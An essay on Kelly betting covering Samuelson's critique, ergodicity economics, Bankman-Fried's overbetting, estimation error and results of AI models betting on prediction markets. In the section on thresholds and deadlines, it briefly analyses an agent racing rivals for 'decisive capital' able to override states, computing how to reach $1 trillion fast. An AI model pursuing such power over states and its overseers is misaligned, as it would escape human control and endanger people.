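Whether a stake is too large depends on what the bettor wants. Staking more than the Kelly fraction slows growth and increases risk, but someone might accept both for a better chance of an enormous fortune. Economists have debated this since the 1960s. The founder of a cryptocurrency exchange once publicly argued for staking five times the Kelly amount.

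### Samuelson's objection

The case for growth rests on Breiman's theorem that a Kelly bettor almost surely pulls ahead of anyone who follows an essentially different strategy. The economist Harry Markowitz, quoted by Ziemba, saw no objection to saying that the Kelly investor therefore "does better" in the long run. The argument seems to apply to anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever they want it for. The essay *on kelly and altruism* adds that, over a long enough run, Kelly betting gives the highest median, first percentile and ninety-ninth percentile.

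The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but disagreed that people should therefore follow Kelly's rule. He begins *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, by granting that whoever maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one". But he had argued in a 1971 paper, reprinted as *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), that this doesn't make the strategy best for him. People value money differently. Economists describe how much a person values each level of wealth with a utility function. Kelly's rule maximises expected utility for someone whose utility function is the logarithm, but generally not for anyone else.

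In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated this with three investors called Tom, Dick and Harriet. In each period, a stock either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal probability. Each investor chooses how much of their wealth W to put in the stock and holds the rest in cash.

| Investor | Utility | Share in the stock | Average gain per period | Typical gain per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
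| Tom | √W | 100% | 112.5% | 0% |
| Dick | ln W | 50% | 56% | 25% |
| Harriet | −1/W | 22% | 25% | 18% |

Dick, the Kelly bettor, has a more than 99.9% chance of being richer than Tom after 100 periods, yet Tom has no reason to copy him. Tom's strategy gives him an average √W about 190 times as high as Dick's would, because he ends up with vastly more in the rare runs where the stock does very well. Over more periods, Dick becomes more certain to finish ahead, but his strategy also becomes worse for Tom, because the sums Tom wins in those rare runs grow faster than their probability shrinks.

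Harriet worries about the opposite extreme. She wants to minimize the average of 1/W, which a few runs ending in near-total loss can keep high. Dick's full Kelly strategy leaves that average unchanged, a fact that also underlies the drawdown formulas, so for Harriet it is exactly as good as never investing, however long she follows it. Her own smaller stake lowers the average by 10% every period.

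Both claims are true because Breiman's theorem is about how often the Kelly bettor is ahead, while expected utility also depends on how far ahead or behind they are. Markowitz identified the difference as whether investors care about their final wealth or the growth rate they achieve. Kelly's rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer for investors who care about growth rate, but it never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy for those who care about final wealth and have a utility function like Tom's or Harriet's.

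Someone who wants the highest expected wealth after 100 independent bets should stake everything on each one, like the all-in player on the 60% coin, just as they would on a single bet. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* lists among the bad arguments for Kelly the popular claim that a person should maximise expected profit on a single bet but growth on repeated ones. Samuelson attacked a similar belief in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), using the example of an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers. The loss per ship becomes more predictable, but the insurer can lose twice as much in total.

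In practice the two sides were fairly close. Ziemba grants that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. Samuelson thought Harriet's tastes fitted the evidence from Wall Street, and Harriet bets roughly half Kelly, like most of the blackjack teams Thorp knew. The wait for Kelly's lead to appear, so long with Thorp's 51% coin, also depends on the risk. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be very long for risky investments such as new businesses, but that a moderate number of bets is enough when the risk is low.

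### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists went wrong when they started averaging over all possible outcomes, because each person experiences only one of them. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) considers a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. Average wealth rises by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, average wealth is about 131 times the starting sum, while median wealth is about 0.5% of it.

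A quantity is ergodic if its average over time, for one player, equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, but its growth rate is. Peters argues that expected utility describes someone who could share winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes, whereas a real player lives through one sequence of tosses and should maximise growth over time. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, that means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did; when they are fixed sums, it means maximising expected wealth. On this view the logarithm comes from the way wealth changes, not from the player's taste, so people who look cautious may just be in different circumstances. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) quotes Kelly, who likewise called utility theory "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was studying.

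Neuroscientists in Copenhagen tested the idea by having the same people gamble in both settings, with fixed sums at stake in one and fixed proportions of their wealth in the other. Participants started each setting with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles. Some began with fixed sums and others with proportions. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found that their choices fitted a roughly linear utility function with fixed sums and a roughly logarithmic one with proportions, as Peters's theory predicts. Software that learns by trial and error doesn't necessarily adjust in this way. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained with a standard algorithm chose how much to stake on an adapted version of Peters's coin and ended up with less than they started with.

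Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility is a rule for choosing between probability distributions, including in decisions a person makes only once. It weighs possible outcomes, which requires no parallel universes or assumptions about how anything develops over time.

They also give a case in which the growth rate is a terrible guide. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round. The second multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. The first has the higher average growth rate because of the second's rare disaster. But after three rounds the first leaves a thousandth of a cent, while the second has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving $10 million. Three rounds are far too few for the disaster to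 appear in a typical run. A growth rate predicts typical wealth only over a period long enough to include the rare events counted in its average.

Doctor and his colleagues also criticised an early version of the Copenhagen experiment. Only 10 of the 312 rounds counted towards the payment, and the experimenters limited the final sums to between zero and about $560, so the proportional gambles didn't fully compound. Those gambles were also harder to evaluate, which may have made people more cautious for reasons unrelated to growth. Another economist, Toda (2023), calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience and complains that Peters never defines the problem he is trying to solve.

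Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the coin, and it gives a person with one bankroll and many bets ahead a good reason to behave like Dick. But Peters and Adamou themselves show, in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), that maximising growth leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility with a particular utility function, which for proportional bets is the logarithm. Tom and Harriet can understand all of this and still prefer a lower growth rate because each values something else more, so the time average doesn't settle what they should do.

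### Bankman-Fried's case for larger stakes

Peters had another reason to distrust utility functions. In his 2011 paper *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he warned that their arbitrariness "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the trading firm Alameda Research and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wrote on Twitter that his utility function was close to linear.

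In a thread on 10 December 2020, Bankman-Fried considered a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under Kelly's rule, someone with $100,000 should stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake something like $50,000. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) reproduces parts of the thread.

He planned to give his money away. People who spend money on themselves benefit less from each extra dollar, but trillions can be spent on problems such as malaria and global warming, so he thought his later dollars would do about as much good as his first. He proposed to maximise the expected logarithm of his own wealth plus a trillion dollars, which is nearly the same as maximising expected wealth as long as his wealth is far below a trillion. He would keep half of the $100,000 back only because someone with no money can't take the next bet.

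His example makes overbetting look safer than it usually is. The bet is so favorable that if a person repeatedly staked half their wealth, or five times Kelly, their typical wealth would still grow at 0.23 per bet, compared with 0.60 at the Kelly stake. On the 60% coin, five times Kelly means staking everything, so the bettor would lose it all on the first tails.

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged Bankman-Fried on this in March 2022, while FTX was still thriving. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes. When Cowen objected that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds, the average number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any are left is about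 0.1%.

Later critics questioned whether Bankman-Fried's utility was linear. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, grants that a donor with linear utility should take bets like these. But a donor funds the best projects first, so the next billion dollars goes to worse ones. She also notes that Bankman-Fried's favourite example, founding FTX with a 20% chance of success, needed no unusual appetite for risk, because almost anyone would accept those odds for a company that size.

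*on kelly and altruism* finds a different mistake. If many donors support the same cause, what matters is the total pool of money they can give, and a donor who owns a small share of it may be right to stake more than the Kelly fraction of their own money. On the 60% coin, the best stake is 20% of the whole pool. If the other donors aren't betting, someone who owns a tenth of the pool should therefore stake everything they have, and someone who owns half should stake 40% of their own money. The size of the world's problems doesn't enter the calculation. Donors should stake a smaller fraction of their money as their share of the pool grows, and by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to the causes he supported.

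FTX and Alameda went bankrupt that November. FTX had lent Alameda its customers' deposits, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. He had continued to claim that FTX was solvent, and White, in *Annotated*, compares his claims with contrary statements from regulators and the company's new chief executive. Haghani, the former LTCM partner, and another White, James, argue that anyone who acts on preferences like Bankman-Fried's will almost surely go bust, because ordinary markets offer plenty of bets with a positive expected profit and a high chance of total loss. Constantin thinks FTX acted on its founder's views about risk, for example by borrowing against its own token, which could bring the company down if the token's price fell.

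Even so, the collapse is weaker evidence about the right size of a bet than it might seem. A person who maximises expected wealth expects to fail most of the time, so a single failure is unsurprising. The fraud also put FTX customers' money at risk. If Alameda had traded only with its owners' capital and willing lenders' loans, it could have gone bankrupt without harming them. The strongest lesson is that failure can be far worse than a balance of zero, which Bankman-Fried's calculation, like most betting formulas, treated as the worst result. Customers lost access to billions of dollars, and charities lost grants they had counted on. Even a donor with linear utility should stake less when failure does that much damage.

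### A threshold and a deadline

Tom, Dick and Harriet all value an extra dollar, however rich they are. But someone who needs a particular sum may care only about reaching it. Decisive capital, meaning enough wealth to override the opposition of states and rivals, is such a threshold. An agent that wants it may also have to reach it before a rival does.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers with a fixed goal in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. When the odds are against the gambler, the best strategy for even-money bets is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal with one win if that is less. In roulette, red wins 18 times in 38, so a player who bets on it using bold play has a 10.6% chance of turning $100 into $800. With $1 bets the chance is practically zero, because the player's average loss on each bet adds up over many spins.

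When the odds favour the gambler and time is unlimited, small bets are safest. A gambler who has $100 and bets $1 at a time on the 60% coin will almost certainly reach $800 eventually. A deadline makes large stakes attractive again. A gambler who needs the $800 after three tosses can get it only by staking everything each time, which works 21.6% of the time. A Kelly bettor would have at most $173 by then.

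Sid Browne solved the problem for continuous trading in 1999. With no interest, the highest possible chance of turning a sum W into a goal G within T years is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(W/G) + S√T),

where S is the yearly Sharpe ratio, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

Suppose a forecaster with S = 2 wants to turn $1 million into $1 trillion in three years. W/G is one in a million, so Φ⁻¹(W/G) is −4.75. Adding S√T, which is 3.46, gives −1.29, so the probability of reaching the goal is Φ(−1.29), or about 10%. With no edge, S is 0 and the formula gives a probability of one in a million, the same as a fair lottery with that prize.

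Under full Kelly, the logarithm of wealth rises by an average of S²T/2 = 6 over the three years, with a standard deviation of 3.46. Multiplying wealth by a million requires a rise of 13.8, which is 2.26 standard deviations above the average, so the Kelly bettor has $1 trillion at the deadline only about 1.2% of the time. (The chance is 1.7% for one who stops betting on first reaching the goal.)

The Kelly bettor usually misses the $1 trillion goal but still gets rich, with a median of $403 million. Browne's strategy gives up that money for a higher chance of reaching the goal. Finkelstein and Whitley proved that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1, which limits how high that chance can be. Reaching $1 trillion adds less to the expected ratio in outcomes where the Kelly bettor is also very rich. The best strategy for reaching the goal therefore ends with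 exactly $1 trillion in the luckiest outcomes, those in which Kelly betting would have produced more than about $35 billion, and with nothing in all the others.

This is how an option with an all-or-nothing payout works. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, credit Browne with discovering the connection and extend his approach to investors who also care how far they fall short of the goal.

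The stakes under Browne's strategy depend on current wealth and the time left. The forecaster starts at about 1.4 times Kelly. If they still have $1 million with a month to go, they stake 8.6 times Kelly. If they have half the goal with a year to go, they stake 0.4 times Kelly, because they are likely to reach the goal anyway and have a lot to lose. Samuelson had found the same pattern in 1971 for people whose utility has an upper limit, whose best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly at low wealth and less at high wealth.

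| Deadline for turning $1 million into $1 trillion, at S = 2 | Chance with full Kelly | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.2% | 10% |
| 5 years | 20% | 39% |
| 7 years | 51% | 70% |
| 10 years | 84% | 94% |

With a long deadline, the two strategies have similar chances of success, so a patient agent has much less reason to overbet. But if the deadline is short, an agent that cares only about reaching the threshold would accept a 90% chance of ending with nothing for a 10% chance of success.

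These chances also assume unlimited borrowing, continuous trading and markets large enough to pay out $1 trillion. At 10% volatility, where the Kelly position is 20 times wealth, the goal-seeker's opening position is about 29 times wealth. If lenders limited positions to twice wealth, the forecaster would have practically no chance of reaching the goal in three years with this strategy.

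## Betting on an edge that is only estimated

The forecasters in these calculations knew their exact edge. A real bettor has to estimate it from limited evidence, and Kelly's formula does not adjust for error in that estimate.

### Growth under wrong beliefs

Let p* be the true probabilities, q the ones that market prices imply and p the bettor's beliefs. Without fees, a Kelly bettor in effect divides all their money between the outcomes in proportion to p, so outcome x multiplies their wealth by p(x)/q(x). The growth rate is the average logarithm of this factor under the true probabilities. It has the same form as for a single contract, and Grady and colleagues write it as

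g = Σ p*(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) = D(p*||q) − D(p*||p).

The first term is the growth rate of a bettor who knows the true probabilities, and the second is the growth lost to the bettor's errors. Growth is positive only if the bettor's beliefs are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by average log score.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 55% chance of happening. A bettor who knows this stakes 10% of their wealth, which grows at a rate of 0.0050 per bet. A bettor who believes the chance is 60% stakes 20%, twice the Kelly fraction. This error lowers the growth rate by 0.0051, making it slightly negative.

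For small edges at even odds, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives the growth rate as 2aδ − a²/2, where a is the share of wealth staked and δ is the true gap between the probability and 50%. A Kelly bettor who misjudges the gap by e stakes 2(δ + e), which makes the growth rate 2δ² − 2e². An error therefore reduces growth by as much as a real gap of the same size adds, so a forecaster who typically finds gaps of two percentage points and misjudges them by two points makes nothing.

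### Beating the market on the wrong score

Many forecasting contests use the Brier score instead of the log score. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster can beat the market on the Brier score and still lose money with Kelly, as in this example from Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*

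| Outcome | True probability | Market price | Forecast | Kelly multiplies wealth by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 80 cents | 64% | 0.8 |
| Second | 10% | 10 cents | 32% | 3.2 |
| Third | 80% | 10 cents | 4% | 0.4 |

The forecaster's average Brier score is 1.26 and the market's is 1.32. The forecaster does better because it rightly gives the first outcome a lower chance than the market does. But the growth rate is

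g = 0.1 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 3.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.64,

so typical wealth falls by 47% per bet. The market's errors are worth 1.46 to someone who knows the truth, but the forecaster's own errors cost 2.09.

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is true. A more specific explanation is that the forecaster has a worse log score than the market. The forecaster gives the outcome that usually happens only a 4% chance, while the market gives it 10%, and log scores depend on the ratio between those numbers. A forecaster who beats the market on log score can't lose money this way in a market without fees, because positive average log growth implies a positive average profit.

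Smaller stakes wouldn't have helped. The Kelly portfolio loses 28% on average, and any fraction of it loses money too.

With a yes-or-no contract, a forecaster can bet on the right side and still lose money. Suppose an event has a 3% chance, the market price implies 6% and the forecaster estimates 0.1%. The forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market and correctly bets against the event, but stakes 98% of their wealth when the right stake is 50%. Each time the event happens, they keep only a sixtieth of their money, and their typical wealth halves about every 11 bets. A smaller stake would solve the problem in this case.

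Gu and colleagues also simulated bets on thousands of archived AI forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both had better Brier scores than the market, yet full Kelly betting on their forecasts lost nearly all of the bankroll. GPT-5.6 Sol's account grew more than thirteenfold, but the uncertainty range was too wide for that figure to mean much.

### The largest edges are often mistakes

Imagine 1,000 contracts that all cost 50 cents and are all priced correctly. A forecaster's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points. About 320 of the contracts will look mispriced by more than five points. A Kelly bettor using these estimates will stake the most on the contracts with the largest errors. Every bet is fair, but a bettor who makes all 1,000 in a row this way will typically lose more than 99% of their money.

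In real markets some of the gaps between estimate and price are genuine, but the same selection happens. The bettor stakes more when an error moves the estimate away from the price, and little or nothing when an error moves it towards the price. The bettor therefore stakes too much overall, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, likewise write that sports bettors often overestimate their chance of winning.

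Some AI forecasters show this pattern clearly. Gu and colleagues call a model brittle if its bets win much less often when its forecast is further from the market's. Grok 4.1 and one version of GPT-5.2 were brittle. Win rates fell more gradually for DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, and stayed roughly flat for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus.

### How much to shrink the stake

The right reduction depends on how large the errors are compared with the real edges. Suppose a forecaster considers many strategies whose true Sharpe ratios S vary around zero with variance s². The forecaster estimates each ratio as x, with an independent error of variance t².

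At full Kelly, the forecaster takes a position with a yearly volatility of x. If they take only a fraction f of it, growth above interest is fxS − f²x²/2. Averaged over all the strategies, xS equals s², because the error is unrelated to the true ratio, and x² equals s² + t². Average growth is therefore

g(f) = fs² − f²(s² + t²)/2,

which is highest at

f = s²/(s² + t²).

Li derives this rule and notes that it isn't new. The rule gives half Kelly when the errors have the same variance as the true edges. Full Kelly then produces no growth, and half Kelly produces half the growth that perfect knowledge of the edges would. If the error variance is twice the variance of the true edges, the best stake is a third of Kelly, and full Kelly loses money. This argument for smaller stakes depends only on growth, so it would apply even to a bettor who didn't mind drawdowns.

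Li also connects the error to the complexity of the forecaster's model. Fitting d parameters to T years of independent data gives an error variance of at least d/T. If the best achievable Sharpe ratio is 1 and the forecaster has ten years of data, a model with ten parameters justifies at most half Kelly, and a model with twenty justifies at most a third of Kelly.

The rule assumes that both the edges and the errors are normally distributed. If most strategies are worthless and a few are superb, it shrinks the estimated edges of the superb ones too much.

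The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* argues that uncertainty about the edge is a reason to bet less, but a commenter replied that a calibrated forecaster has already taken that uncertainty into account. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) Li's analysis largely settles the disagreement. The fraction f is exactly the factor by which a Bayesian would shrink the raw estimate before betting, so staking f times Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as staking full Kelly on the corrected one. Staking f times Kelly on the corrected estimate would apply the correction twice.

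Full Kelly betting requires forecasts that are calibrated given the market price, as well as overall. A forecaster's 70% predictions might come true 70% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the market price implies a 50% chance, and those are the cases in which the forecaster bets.

### Blending the forecast with the price

One way to correct for this is to average the forecast with the market price. If a bettor gives weight α to their own probability p and the rest to the price q, the Kelly fraction becomes

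(αp + (1 − α)q − q)/(1 − q) = α(p − q)/(1 − q).

That is α times the original stake, so betting half Kelly is the same as betting full Kelly with a probability halfway between the forecast and the price. *Never Go Full Kelly* recommends half Kelly for someone who knows as much as the market but knows different things, and a third of Kelly for someone whose private knowledge is about half as important as the market's.

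The shrinkage rule gives the same weights. The true edge is the market's error, so s² is the variance of the market's errors and t² is the variance of the forecaster's errors. This requires the two sets of errors to be independent, which is unlikely if the forecaster and the other traders read the same news.

William Benter used blending to bet on horse races in Hong Kong. By the end of their first season there, in 1986, he and his partner Alan Woods had lost $120,000. In *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008), he describes how to combine a model of the horses with the probabilities implied by the public's bets. Each horse's final probability is proportional to

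(model's probability)^a × (public's probability)^b,

and the bettor chooses a and b to fit past races, preferably ones that played no part in building the model. If the model contains nothing that the odds don't already reflect, a comes out close to zero and there is no edge to bet on.

Unlike an average, the formula can produce a probability outside the range of the two estimates. When the model and the public rely on separate evidence, the true probability may be more extreme than either estimate. If a and b add up to more than 1, the formula can give a clear favourite in a large field a probability above 20% when both the model and the public rate it at 20%.

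Benter didn't rely on blending alone. According to Grady and colleagues, he also staked only a fraction of Kelly to allow for estimation errors.

### How long an edge takes to verify

The average yearly return over T years has a standard error equal to the yearly standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing this by the yearly standard deviation gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, about 1/√T. Recording returns daily instead of monthly hardly improves these estimates, because average growth over a period depends only on starting and ending wealth.

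After four years, the standard error of the estimated annual Sharpe ratio is still 0.5. If the true ratio is S, the estimate will on average be two standard errors above zero after 4/S² years, but half the time it will still be below that threshold. An 80% chance of exceeding the threshold takes about twice as long.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio S | Doubling time at full Kelly | Wait for two standard errors on average | Wait for an 80% chance of two standard errors |
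|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 5 months | 11 months |

The doubling time and the time needed to reach two standard errors on average are both inversely proportional to the square of S. Typical wealth at full Kelly would therefore multiply by about 7.4 by the time the edge reaches two standard errors, whatever its size. The same holds for individual bets. A forecaster who is right 51% of the time at even odds needs about 10,000 bets to reach two standard errors, and one who is right 60% of the time needs about 100.

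A bettor can start before the edge is proven, keep updating the estimate, and apply the shrinkage rule with t² = 1/T, so that the stakes grow as evidence accumulates. The lost growth adds up over time, leaving this bettor's average log wealth ½ ln(1 + s²T) below that of someone who knew the edges from the start.

If Sharpe ratios are typically around 2, perfect knowledge of them would multiply typical wealth by about 22,000 over five years, and not knowing them divides that by 4.6. If they are typically around 0.5, perfect knowledge would multiply wealth by only 1.9, and not knowing them divides that by 1.5. Having to learn the edge therefore takes most of a mediocre forecaster's profit but delays an excellent forecaster only slightly, as long as the edge lasts.

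Searching through many strategies makes verification much harder. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45 over five years by luck alone. To correct for this, Li deducts √(2 ln N) standard errors from the estimated Sharpe ratio of the best of N strategies. This deduction reduces an estimated Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years to zero or below if the search covered more than about 12 strategies.

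Stories about successful bettors raise a similar problem. If prices are right, no strategy has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying its owner's money by 1,000. The founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi claimed a gain of about 57,000 times, which luck alone would produce for at most about one account in 57,000. Such a gain is good evidence of skill if the trader was picked in advance, but weaker evidence if people heard of the trader because of the win.

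### Stakes that allow for error

Several researchers have tested stakes that allow for estimation error. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, found that shrinking the standard Kelly stakes gave better results in simulations and on tennis bets. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, got the best returns from robust optimisation, which finds stakes that work reasonably well across a range of plausible probabilities. This method also involved staking much less than standard Kelly. Metel took the uncertainty from the statistical model that produced the probabilities, so the method can't protect a bettor if that model leaves out something important.

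*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) proposes using options to hedge against estimation errors. In its model, a share price either rises or falls by a fixed factor in each period. Options add nothing if the investor estimates those factors correctly. If the estimate is wrong, a Kelly portfolio with options does better or worse than one without, depending on the direction of the error, and a suitable mixture of the two portfolios is robust in the long run. But the model prices the option using the same mistaken estimate, so an investor trading against better-informed option sellers might not get this protection.

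Gu and colleagues offer a guarantee for forecasters who beat the market on the Brier score, even if they don't know the true probabilities. Their "proper betting" strategy buys or sells each contract in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In their three-outcome example, the forecaster sells 0.32 contracts on the first outcome, buys 0.44 on the second and sells 0.12 on the third, for an average profit of 14 cents. Kelly divides each gap by the price, so it bets three times as heavily against the third outcome as against the first, but the third usually happens.

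The strategy also made money in a small live test on Kalshi. The guarantee requires a market deep enough to absorb the bets and a forecaster who is better than the market on the chosen score. It can take a long time to establish that the forecaster is better. The guarantee covers only the average profit, not how much of their wealth the forecaster should stake, so a forecaster who bets too much can still go broke.

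## What AI forecasters have earned when they bet

Researchers have let AI models bet in simulations, on archived prices and, in a few cases, with real money. Most of the models lost money. The real-money profits come from two very small accounts. Some recent models have come close to the market's accuracy or slightly passed it.

### A season of football bets

KellyBench, published in April 2026, scores a model by the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. Grady and colleagues gave five models historical match data and bookmakers' odds and had them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models wrote their own forecasting programs and chose their own stakes, but had to place at least one bet of a penny or more on each of the 120 matchdays. Each model bet through the season five times.

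| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Growth per bet implied by log scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | −0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | −0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | −0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | −0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | −0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

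The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% accounts for part of this, because a bettor whose picks are no better than the odds loses about five pence of every pound staked. The models' forecasts were also less accurate than the odds. The last column comes from the gap between each model's log score and the market's on the bets the model placed. That gap is the growth rate of a full-Kelly bettor who pays no margin. At a growth rate of −0.016 per bet, typical wealth halves every 43 bets.

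GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per season. At full Kelly, that many bets would have lost it about 84% of its money, but its losses were much smaller because it staked far less. In one run it concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

Two people also tried the task, with a week each to build a model. One, who had two years' experience of football modelling, made 5.1% from 39 bets, though by that person's own probabilities there was a 38% chance of losing money. The other, a deep-learning researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both beat every AI model's average in the standard runs. When Opus 4.6 received the checklist that betting experts had written for grading the strategies, its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%, so the standard runs probably understate what the models could have done with the same data.

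### Real accounts

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger real-money test called Prediction Arena. Six leading AI models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. Those losses correspond to growth rates between about −1.1 and −2.4 a year. At that pace, the best account would have halved every seven and a half months and the worst every three and a half.

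Gu and colleagues did much better on the same exchange with a far smaller account. They gave $200 to Gemini 3 and ran it for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it forecast the open markets, except those with ambiguous rules or question types that language models tend to forecast badly. Their proper-betting rule set the positions. After 236 filled orders across 129 markets and $26.31 in fees, the account held $360.67, a gain of 80%, which is a pace that would double the money about once a month.

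Much of the return came from a few trades. Without the three best and three worst, it drops to 24%. The account's annualized Sharpe ratio was 3.35, but its standard error over 26 days is about 3.7, so the result is less than one standard error above zero. Gu and colleagues report a narrower 90% interval, from 0.9 to 6.1. They ran the test to see whether the strategy could stay profitable after real spreads and fees, and they say the test was too small to establish a reliable trading edge. One of the paper's five authors works at Kalshi Research.

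The other profitable account belongs to Raven-Agent, a system that Wang and colleagues built to trade on Polymarket. It had made $53.92 over 20 predictions, far too few to establish an edge, and still had $251 in open positions.

### Accuracy against the market price

Comparing forecasts with prices gives more evidence than the results of a handful of small accounts, and it doesn't depend on how the models stake their money. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made this comparison on 144 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they saved what several search services returned for each question. After the outcomes were known, they had the models forecast from those saved results without seeing the market price.

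All the models trailed the market. Near even odds, a full-Kelly bettor's growth rate is about twice the difference between the market's Brier score and the bettor's.

| Model | How far its Brier score trailed the market | Implied growth per bet, before fees | Simulated profit per dollar staked, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.018 | −0.036 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.022 | −0.044 | −5.7 cents |
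| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.028 | −0.056 | −3.8 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.028 | −0.056 | −5.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.046 | −0.092 | −3.7 cents |

At these growth rates, typical wealth would halve in somewhere between 8 and 19 bets. (GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the questions had settled, so Tao and colleagues used it only as a check. It showed no sign of knowing the answers.)

The conversion overstates how well overconfident forecasters would do. Events that Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. If a market correctly priced such events at 38 cents, a full-Kelly bettor who trusted these forecasts would typically lose about 40% of their wealth per bet.

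The last column comes from a simulation that bet $1 whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. The simulation paid half the bid–ask spread and Kalshi's fee on each bet, and held the bet until the question settled. At a price of 50 cents, the fee alone is 3.5 cents per dollar staked, so the losses are close to what someone with no edge would lose to costs. The results are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for every model that runs from a loss of more than 20 cents to a gain of more than 15.

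Selling at the next collection, usually two days later, was worse, losing 11 to 14 cents per dollar. This was partly because the bettor paid the costs twice and partly because prices tended to move away from the model's forecast.

Tao and colleagues also blended the average of the four main models' forecasts with the price, giving the models a weight of 20%. At each question's final forecast, the blend had a Brier score of 0.179, slightly worse than the 0.176 for the price alone. By the shrinkage argument, the right stake on these forecasts was close to zero.

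Three of Raven-Agent's developers got a better result for AI a month earlier, though without placing any bets. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, a test in which models research past questions using only material published before 1 July 2026. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several open-weight models. On the 54 of its 287 questions that matched Polymarket contracts, six models came close to the market's accuracy, and the best three were slightly ahead.

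FABench reports accuracy on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and the six models scored from 1.8 points below the market to 2.7 points above it. If the market's Brier score was about 0.18, as in ForecastGym, these gaps imply growth rates from roughly −0.03 to +0.04 per bet before fees. At the upper rate, a bettor's money would double in about 16 bets, but 54 questions are too few to make that rate reliable. If a model's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the Brier gap is about 0.02, nearly as large as the best model's lead over the market.

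Someone who bets full Kelly on forecasts that match the market's log score can expect a growth rate of zero before fees and a negative one after them. Blending the forecasts with the market price might still improve on the price alone, but FABench didn't test this.

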